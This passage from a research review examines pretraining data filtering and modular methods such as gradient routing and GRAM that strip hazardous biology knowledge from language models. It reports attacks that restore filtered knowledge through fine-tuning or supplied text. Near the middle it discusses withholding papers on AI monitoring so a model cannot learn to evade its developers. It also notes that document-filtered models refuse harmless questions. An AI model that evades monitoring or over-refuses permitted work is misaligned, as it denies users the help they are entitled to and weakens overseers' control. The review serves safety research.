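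A developer that only wants to restrict a model might accept the single classifier's false alarms. It would lose about 2% of its data, though mostly from neighbouring subjects such as medicine and cell biology. Rathi and Radford report that even a poor classifier can work well if its threshold is lowered so that it misses less and flags more, and that some training methods can tolerate a limited number of missing tags. However, a tag with 4.5% precision is nearly useless for tracing.

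Essential AI's tests on mathematics show the same problem with real data. It estimates that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most large collections draw on. Essential AI chose 42 websites that people had judged to be at least 90% mathematical and measured how many of their pages each method found. A simple word-based classifier found 98.5% of these sites' pages, but it flagged 47.9% of the entire sample. If the 0.5% estimate is right, at most about one flagged page in a hundred was mathematics. With a stricter threshold, the classifier flagged 3.8% of the sample and found 74.6% of those sites' pages.

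The mathematics label in Essential AI's taxonomy did far better, finding 98.0% while flagging only 0.5%. A large drop in false alarms is therefore possible, at least for a subject with distinctive notation and plenty of examples. However, the test was easy because pages on dedicated mathematics sites are simple to recognise. It doesn't show how often the label would catch a proof on a page mostly about something else, such as a travel blog.

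Developers can also narrow the collection before using a slower, more accurate classifier. Essential AI ran a specialised mathematics classifier on only the 116 million documents already labelled as mathematics, rather than on all 23.6 billion. To find hazardous material, a developer might first select biology documents and then search them for dangerous virology, which would be less rare there than in the full collection. But a false-positive rate measured on random web pages would underestimate the rate on biology documents, because most web pages are nothing like virology.

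### Errors that a better classifier won't fix

Some disagreements about labels come from how the categories are defined. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that its taxonomy labels only 61.9% of the documents in FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as mathematics, even counting second labels. Many of the rest are physics or economics. Yet when Essential AI further trained the same model on each of several collections, FineMath produced the best results on a test of school mathematics. A developer that removed every document with a mathematics label would have left more than a third of FineMath in place.

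Experts don't always agree on which categories fit a document. In *SCALE* (2026), 22 specialists judged whether concepts fitted research papers in their fields. Where two experts rated the same concept, they agreed 76% of the time, not corrected for chance. People also divide a field into different categories. For *TaxoBench* (2026), two computer-science graduate students independently sorted the same sets of papers into taxonomies, and how well their categories matched a reference taxonomy depended heavily on whose taxonomy was used as the reference. If a regulator's experts disagree that often, a classifier that matches one of them perfectly will still assign some labels that another considers wrong.

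A mostly harmless document can also contain a few sensitive passages. WebOrganizer labels each document by its most prominent topic, so a long family memoir with two pages on culturing a pathogen would correctly count as "Social Life". *Data Scout* (2026), a program that collects web pages on a chosen subject, classifies pages as relevant or not using only their first 1,024 characters. Tagging shorter units helps, which is why Rathi and Radford tag tokens. They cite earlier data-cleaning work that often found unwanted text in otherwise benign documents, so deleting whole documents also removed a lot of good data.

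Combinations of documents are harder to label. In Gupta and colleagues' toy-rocket example, both textbooks are correctly labelled as ordinary science, so a better classifier wouldn't help. A developer would have to look at sets of documents, and a billion documents make about 500 quadrillion pairs alone.

### Languages, code, images and whose writing gets filtered

Most of this evidence comes from English. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discard pages that a language detector doesn't recognise as English, then assign each remaining page to one of 105 subject categories. Idahl and colleagues cover 57 languages, but about 35% of their training documents are in English. Their released labels cover only English and 14 other European languages, and they concede that their per-language test samples may be too small to reveal differences in reliability. An overall score of 0.779 is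 therefore weak evidence about how the system would label a virology page in Korean.

Simple filtering rules can fail before any classifier runs. Idahl and colleagues give the example of rules that require a full stop at the end of a line, which make no sense for languages that don't use one. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with technical English. One common rule, meant to remove garbled text, discards pages in which less than 80% of the characters are letters, including pages full of formulas. With the usual set of rules, they would have kept 32.6% of their 39.1 billion documents. After dropping five rules, loosening three others and exempting pages labelled as mathematics, science or code, they kept 87.3%. Because the exemption depends on these labels, a mislabelled technical page can still be removed.

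Essential AI's final classifier finds 97.1% of the pages on a set of well-known programming sites, compared with 25.2% for a simple word-based classifier. But a computer science label doesn't distinguish malware from a tool for testing a company's defences, and the two may share most of their code. These classifiers also read only text, so they miss most of what images contain. WebOrganizer files a page whose text mainly describes a video or picture gallery under "Truncated", along with paywalled articles. A laboratory diagram with a two-line caption would probably end up in the same category.

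Filters can also discard writing by some kinds of people more than writing by others. Wettig and colleagues measured how the mix of topics and formats in their 200 billion tokens changes when a developer keeps only the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores highest for educational value. Science and technology rises from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and health from 6.5% to 14.3%. Pages about social life fall from 4.8% to 1.3%, and fashion and beauty from 2.4% to 0.3%. Personal blogs shrink from 22.9% to 16.2%, and comment sections by almost half, to 4.4%. DCLM, another popular quality filter, instead raises comment sections to 12.4%. These effects on comment sections come from the examples used to train each filter, not from an explicit rule.

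These figures describe topics and formats. Measuring bias against a dialect or social group would require information about the writers. There is good reason to expect such bias. Idahl and colleagues note that a filter trained on Wikipedia prefers prose like Wikipedia's and scores conversational text lower, which would presumably disadvantage dialects used mostly in conversation. They also warn that their own manual may encode biases against underrepresented languages and cultures. A hazard filter could make similar mistakes, such as flagging drug users' forums for their vocabulary while passing a formal paper on the same chemistry.

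### Topic labels and hazard labels

A general-purpose model can usually label a text by topic. Labelling it by hazard is harder, because the label depends on what somebody could do with the text. The labeller has to know which steps in making a weapon are hard, which are already described in textbooks, and whether a particular document supplies something that was missing. For example, the top level in Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme depends on whether a virus has gained traits beyond those of known natural strains. Few people can judge that, and most of them are busy with other work.

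WebOrganizer and *Essential-Web v1.0* have no hazard category. The closest equivalent in the newer systems is a safety score. Idahl and colleagues rate each document on a five-point scale for inappropriate or harmful content, and Li and colleagues remove pages that score badly on a similar measure. These scores may work well for pornography or abuse, but a soberly written paper on viral transmissibility would probably pass as safe. Idahl and colleagues say their safety labels are no substitute for a dedicated moderation system.

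Testing a hazard classifier would also take a lot of expert time. To measure a recall of about 95% to within two percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 450 documents that belong in the category. If such documents make up 0.1% of the collection, experts would have to read about 450,000 random pages to find them. At five minutes a page, this would take one person nearly twenty years of full-time work. Evaluators could reduce the reading by concentrating on pages that a classifier already flags, but they would then learn little about the hazardous pages it misses completely. Essential AI avoided this problem for mathematics by using websites that everyone agrees are mathematical. An equivalent list for biological weapons may not exist, and publishing one would be unwise.

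The large models that normally do the labelling may also refuse to label some documents. Idahl and colleagues found that content filters on commercial models sometimes rejected problematic documents, so they had to label a small number by hand. A developer with its own model can switch such filters off. Outside researchers and auditors often can't, so they would lose automated labelling for some of the documents they most need to categorise.

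Hazard labels are sensitive because they show where the dangerous material is. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their safety labels to find unsafe content, but argue that releasing only the labels and short descriptions, without the documents, limits the risk. This gives modest protection, since each record also includes the document's identifier in the source collection, which lets anyone match it to the original text. For labels such as "inappropriate", the harm is probably small. A public list of the web pages most useful for making a pathogen more transmissible would be more dangerous, and the danger would grow with the classifier's accuracy. Developers would have good reason to keep such labels secret, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

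## Experiments that remove tagged data before training

Finding out what labelled text does to a model takes an experiment, even when the labels are accurate. The most direct way to test whether virology papers make a model good at virology is to train two models that are alike except that one never sees the papers. If that model does worse at virology and equally well at everything else, the papers probably explain the difference. Comparing existing models is much less reliable, because developers with more virology in their data usually also have more data of every kind, larger models and better engineers.

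The test has limits even when researchers run it well. They normally replace the removed documents so that both models train on the same amount of text, which means they measure the effect of swapping one kind of text for another. They also measure the effect of removing everything the filter caught, which may be much broader than the intended category. Training is expensive, so most teams train only one model for each condition and can't easily tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

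### Removing biothreat knowledge from web text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, while other public studies of harmful-content filtering at the time used fewer than 2 billion. The first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half a mix of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and practice exercises. Developers often save such material for the end of pretraining because it improves a model's performance.

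The keyword list had 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues included a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a set of labelled papers were in papers on biothreat subjects, which kept some ordinary biology terms off the list. In a test where more than a third of the documents were targets, the list caught 98% of the targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Targets are far rarer on the web, so most of the documents the list flagged there were presumably harmless.

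The second-stage classifier learned from about 198,000 documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so a language model rewrote some of them as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text.

The main results concern two versions of the filter. The strong version uses only the keyword list, and it removed 8.4% of the documents in the web phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak version filters the web phase the same way, but in the final phase the classifier checks the documents that the list flags, and the filter removed 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues replaced these removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science.

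Even with the classifier running in both phases, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text. Filtering took a larger share of machine time. It occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the chip-hours that one training run takes, perhaps because keyword searches leave such chips idle. A developer that trains several models on the same text would need to filter it only once.

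### What the filtered models hadn't learned

O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test written by specialists. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three existing models also picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers together and they check which one it rates as most probable.

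| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat knowledge, harder version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filters cut the model's advantage over guessing by 40–50% on multiple-choice questions and removed nearly all of it on the harder version. General performance changed little, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

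There is good evidence that removing the data caused the fall in biothreat knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with four combinations of the filters, and all four fell by 6 to 9 points on multiple choice and by 10 to 12 on the harder version. A single fall of 8 points would be weak evidence, because scores can apparently differ by about that much by chance. On LAMBADA, a general test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the model trained with the weak filter scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered model, and it is hard to see how removing virology would cause that.

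The researchers also considered whether the filtered model scored lower because the filter had removed exam-style text. After extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the filtered and unfiltered models each gained about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

### Whether the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo safeguards added to a finished model, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or trying to scramble what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best post-training safeguards they tried. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also undid the post-training safeguards,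 so a user could remove them by accident, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that 10,000 training steps on the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost less than $100 in computing time. They treat that much training as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as training that the models withstood. Both teams would probably agree that computing power isn't the main obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects an open-weight model only as long as the removed text is hard to find, and much of that text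 came from the public web.

### When the information is in the prompt

The filtered models did much better when the prompt contained the information they needed. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to read and use a passage.

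This matters more for a system that searches the web than for one that answers from memory. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a fact in a single abstract. It is less reassuring if the material is long, technical and scattered, because a novice would want help putting it together.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop the models from using the abstracts. It worked best when combined with filtering. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

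The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of the withheld material only for approved scientists.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its own version of the experiment with a wider target that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

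Filtering reduced a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%, shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. That calculation is fair, but the advantage was already small and two-thirds of it remained. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues chose the filtering threshold from several they had tried, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

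They also built six types of classifier and compared them on synthetic documents, since they had no labelled real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on every document, so in one version of the filter it rechecked only those that the smaller model flagged. That version did not reduce weapons knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data, and that model's score rose slightly.

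The classifier that did best in the labelling test made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A regulator that certified filters by their F1 scores could have approved the wrong one.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used their token tags to remove medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology. They did this in two ways, which the hydroponic farm article can illustrate. With masking, the model reads the words "E. coli and salmonella" but isn't trained to predict them. It can still learn something from them, because they help it predict the next words, about fresh vegetables. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

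Filtering out individual tokens should be more precise than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens they filtered out from 3% to 50%. Token filtering consistently did less damage than document filtering to a model's ability to predict biology papers, for the same damage to its ability to predict medical papers.

Filtering had larger effects on their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-removal figure is partly a result of the method, because a model never trained to predict medical words will be bad at predicting them, so other tests are more informative. On two medical licensing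 and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. In free-form answers to health questions, the token-filtered models were correct ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered one, with errors such as describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

A later comparison makes the gain in precision look less certain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained matched models with up to about a billion parameters and measured their loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when a model assigns those answers lower probability. In the largest models, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology. Token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01, so the ratio between the two subjects stayed at about three to one. The two methods also had similar ratios at the three smaller model sizes. These figures suggest that token filtering is stronger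 than document filtering, but not clearly more selective.

That doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who tested a range of thresholds, whereas Glarou and Jaggi chose theirs to suit a different comparison. The two teams also measured biology differently. But a developer deciding whether to tag every word would want the question settled on exams as well as on text prediction.

The two studies also raise doubts about how durable filtering is. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to make their largest document-filtered model predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. With token filtering, they needed 230,000. Rathi and Radford found that reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as reversing a leading unlearning method, while reversing token removal took 13 times as much. O'Brien's team reported a far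 larger margin for document filtering. But the studies used different measures, and a small model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers more easily than it can learn enough to pass an exam.

Glarou and Jaggi propose using some of the removed documents instead of discarding them all. Every fifty training steps, they reverse the usual update for a batch of medical text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. In the largest model, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery to about 2.1 million tokens, some twenty times as much as with filtering alone. This method would require a developer to keep the hazardous documents throughout training.

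### Biological models without viral data

Models of proteins and genomes are smaller and more specialised than language models, and developers usually release their weights. Developers left some viral data out of the training sets for two of the best-known models. The open version of ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

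ESM3's open version became markedly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but lost little accuracy on other proteins. Evo 2 performed poorly at a similar task for viruses that infect people, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. However, Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included the viral genomes, so some of its poor performance may have other causes.

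Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As expected, filtering at the largest size clearly made predictions about mutations in viral proteins less accurate and made no visible difference for other proteins. Later training on the withheld kinds of data restored nearly all of the lost performance in these models and also improved Evo 2's performance on viral data.

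Most of the loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models also handled best. For some other families the change was close to zero, apparently because the unfiltered models hadn't learned much about them. An average for "viral proteins" could therefore make the filter look like a broader safeguard than it is. This matters for Bloomfield's data levels, which group viruses by the danger they pose. A virus's danger doesn't indicate how much a model learns from its sequences, which only experiments like these can measure.

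### Would it work on a larger model?

No published experiment of this kind has used a model close to the size of a leading commercial one. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland's team all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, which seems encouraging at first sight. Roland's team tested language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Filtered models also improve as they grow, but Maiwald and colleagues explain that the gap widens because unfiltered models improve faster. As their models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a measure of accuracy on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, even though the filtered models had never been shown the proteins they were predicting. Someone worried about misuse cares about how capable a model is, and a large enough filtered model could be more capable than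 a small unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford also say the trend might reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or work it out from a handful of examples in a prompt. They suggest that such a model would at least have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. This would help when a company runs the model on its own servers, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy.

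The reliance on multiple-choice questions also weakens the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge and that a real biological threat may require other skills, such as using tools or interpreting images. In one experiment, they added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse the filtered models further, but the models' scores often rose. The documents contained little that was true, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models spot patterns in the answers. Since false text can raise scores, a high score is probably weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge than a low score is of ignorance.

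### The cost to legitimate biology

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences now available and says that recent studies found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. However, a vaccine researcher needs a model that is good at tasks related to the filtered data.

The studies are less reassuring about subjects close to the one removed. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages chemistry and biology. They avoided this by choosing a threshold at which the filter also had only a modest effect on weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering caused a slight loss in biology besides the intended loss in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the target. Their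 filtered models may well be worse at ordinary virology, a loss that would count as a success under the experiment's design.

Better classifiers can reduce the loss of useful knowledge by keeping harmless documents, but they can't eliminate it when the same paper has both harmless and harmful uses. For such material, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could train the filtered model and then teach a copy the missing subject.

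A more basic uncertainty is which documents need to be removed. The experiments show that removing 8% or 9% of documents lowers biothreat knowledge, but not whether removing a well-chosen 1% would have done the same, which a biologist who objects to the filter would want to know.

### Facts and manners

Developers filtered toxic text long before they worried about virology, with more mixed results. Removing insults and slurs makes a model less toxic on average. But in earlier studies that Rathi and Radford review, models trained on filtered data were also worse at recognising toxic text and harder to train to respond properly to abusive users.

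In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining method that includes a safety filter, arguing that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of that team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complied.

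O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as virology, because a model can get it only from a small part of its training data. They suggest it doesn't work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. A model can't guess the name of a gene it has never read about, but it can assemble an insult from ordinary words.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiments suggest a similar explanation. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many harmless ones. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to learn to decline questions containing unfamiliar words. Toxic language doesn't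 provide this signal, because the same words appear in other contexts in the training data.

The same filtered models had trouble distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. This is a problem for dual-use subjects such as virology, because a model that had never learned the subject could probably learn to refuse all questions about it but would be poor at identifying which ones were safe to answer.

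The distinction between knowledge and behaviour fits the results so far but is not yet established. It rests largely on comparing an experiment that used 6.9-billion-parameter models and biology papers with one that used much smaller models trained to follow instructions, and the two used different attacks. A stronger test would start from the same training data, filter out facts for one model and toxic language for another, and attack both models in the same way.

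Some filtering targets involve both knowledge and inclination. Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both suggest filtering out material that might help an AI system deceive its developers, such as papers on how they monitor it. If the distinction between knowledge and inclination holds, this could keep a model from knowing how the monitoring works, but it would do much less about any inclination to evade it. Rathi and Radford expect their results to carry over to such material, but they tested only medicine.

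## Experiments that confine tagged data to separable parts of a model

Filtering the training data gives every user the same model. If a developer removes virology, a vaccine laboratory loses it too, and the developer has to train a second model to serve the laboratory. With four sensitive subjects, users might need any of sixteen combinations, and each would require its own training run. Even two runs would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

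Some researchers keep tagged data in the training set and use the tags to decide which parameters learn from it, so that the company running the model can switch a subject on or off for each user. For this to work, what the model learns from that data has to stay in those parameters, and the rest of the model has to perform well without them.

### Separate experts and gradient routing

The simplest design gives each subject its own sub-network, or expert. DEMix (2022) trains each expert only on text from its own domain. An expert on a small subject therefore has little text from which to learn both the subject and ordinary grammar and vocabulary. When Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on one large category and four small ones, it did far worse than every other method they tested. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model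 Architecture*, also divided training domains among experts. Their concern came from computer security, where information should reach only the people cleared to receive it.

Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, keeps a single shared network and blocks some parameter updates according to each batch's tag. When the network trains on a virology paper, it can use everything it has learned about English, but the updates mainly change the parameters set aside for virology.

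### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a block of simple units called an MLP, which processes the result. In their largest test, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for the target category and kept all other parameters general.

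The training program handles each text according to its tag:

- If the text belongs to the target category, the whole model predicts it. The program calculates the gradient for every parameter, then sets the general parameters' share to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
- If the text is definitely general, the program switches off the reserved part while the model makes its predictions. The general parameters learn to work without it.
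- If the text has no reliable tag, training proceeds normally and every parameter can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever they had learned.

The 2024 version blocked the learning signal earlier, in the values that pass between parts of the network. This disrupted training for the rest of the model and still let some target text change general parameters. On Shilov's biology test, the 2024 version's final result was about the same as that of a model with simple filtering a fifth of the way through training.

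### How much untagged text leaks into the general part

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish untagged to imitate a classifier's misses. With a fifth of it untagged, the general part of the model could learn from 144 million tokens of Spanish. But after they removed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

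Shilov and colleagues call the ratio between these numbers leakage:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every Spanish story that the filter misses. Leakage from masking also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. When the tags were complete, though, masking removed Spanish no better than filtering did, and it generally left the model somewhat worse at English.

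Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two share few words, but biology is harder to separate from related subjects. Shilov and colleagues tested the biology case by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They used topic scores from Wikipedia's classifier to give each article one topic, so the biology in an article about medicine went untagged. They compared masking with two ways of filtering the data. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

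They reported the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have matched the result with 38% less computing power.

| Subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters' penalties on general knowledge are negative because general articles replaced the removed ones, giving those models extra training on general topics. Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the better trade-off, since it left less biology knowledge at any given level of performance on neighbouring subjects. However, a developer has to choose between finished models, and in those, masking removed slightly more biology than the narrow filter but did much more damage to medicine and chemistry. A hospital would probably prefer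 the narrow filter, unless the biology it failed to remove was dangerous.

Masking held up well against an attacker who trains the model further. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed about 13 million tokens of biology, while the masked model needed 92 million, the same as the broadly filtered model and slightly more than the narrowly filtered one.

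The version with these results would serve two kinds of user poorly, because it was bad at biology even with the reserved part switched on (a penalty of 85%). Sixty-four units per layer may have been too few, and they had to learn the subject almost alone. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the reserved part and let biology text update some of the shared parameters. The penalty fell to 30% with the reserved part on and was 88% with it off. Letting biology text train more of the network made the model better at biology in both settings.

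### Adding a module for each subject

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, are the method that Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, published in July 2026 with collaborators at Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each tagged subject to the MLP in every layer. The output of the layer is a sum:

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1 because every user gets the core. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code, in that order, a vaccine laboratory would get the settings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the layer would add the virology module's output to the core's. The public would get (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which leaves only the core. The developer can remove a module permanently by deleting its weights.

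During training, each batch of text has a tag that determines which modules take part.

On a batch tagged virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The program always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment on dual-use subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this step by describing the core's general weights as frozen.

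On a core batch, the core usually makes the prediction alone. In the same experiment, the program switches on a random module with a probability of 0.2 and updates both the core and the module. This prevents the modules from interfering with general tasks later. In a test without it, the core performed well alone but noticeably worse with a module on. When the program switched on a module for every core batch, the core came to depend on the modules and performed badly without them.

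Updating the core on tagged text also involves a trade-off. In a test on children's stories, never updating the core on tagged text gave the strongest separation, but the model was worse at both general stories and the tagged topics, even with the topics' modules on. Always updating it improved performance on both kinds of story, but the core then learned much of what the modules were supposed to contain.

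### What a compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues measure ability by a model's loss on text about each subject. Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects, so they convert each one to a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss throughout training and fit a smooth curve to the record. Then they find the point on the curve where the ordinary model had the same loss as the model they are testing:

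compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss / steps it needed to reach its own final loss

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the tested model by step 6,000, the ratio is 0.60. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary one, and a ratio above 1 means it is better. For a subject the developer wants to remove, a lower ratio is better.

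Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a large difference in steps can correspond to a small difference in loss. A ratio of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge has gone. If loss were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a model with that ratio would have a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

### Children's stories

The first test of GRAM used two million short synthetic stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model with modules for four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. They also tested DEMix, LoRA, and an unlearning method called MaxEnt. LoRA trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for an existing model, and they trained one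 for each of the four topics on top of a model trained only on the other 44.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

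With a single training run, GRAM almost exactly reproduced the filtered models. DEMix had the lowest scores on removed topics only because it performed poorly on everything, so a low ratio on a removed topic means little unless the ratio on the other topics is high.

In one sample prompt, a farm boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continues the story with Samuel finding a small, glowing alien when the alien module is on, and seeing tiny silver robots working in the fields when it is off. The second version is still coherent and close to science fiction, but has no aliens.

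Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78, because a model can learn from stories about other topics most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens. GRAM and filtering also share a weakness. With both methods, fine-tuning on just 128 stories per topic recovered about half of the difference between a kept topic and a removed one (last column).

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules to 20 while keeping the total amount of tagged text fixed. General performance was stable, but removal became slightly less complete, presumably because each module had less text to learn from.

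### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used an 800-million-parameter model and about 16 billion tokens of general text. The four tagged subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The Lisp code represented a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, so that removing a module would test knowledge of a subject rather than familiarity with the format of a paper.

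GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed. With the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98. Filtering required five times as much training as GRAM to produce the five combinations tested. However, GRAM's training program used the tagged text three or four times as often as the ordinary model's did, to compensate for a flaw in how it combined updates, and this probably helped the modules.

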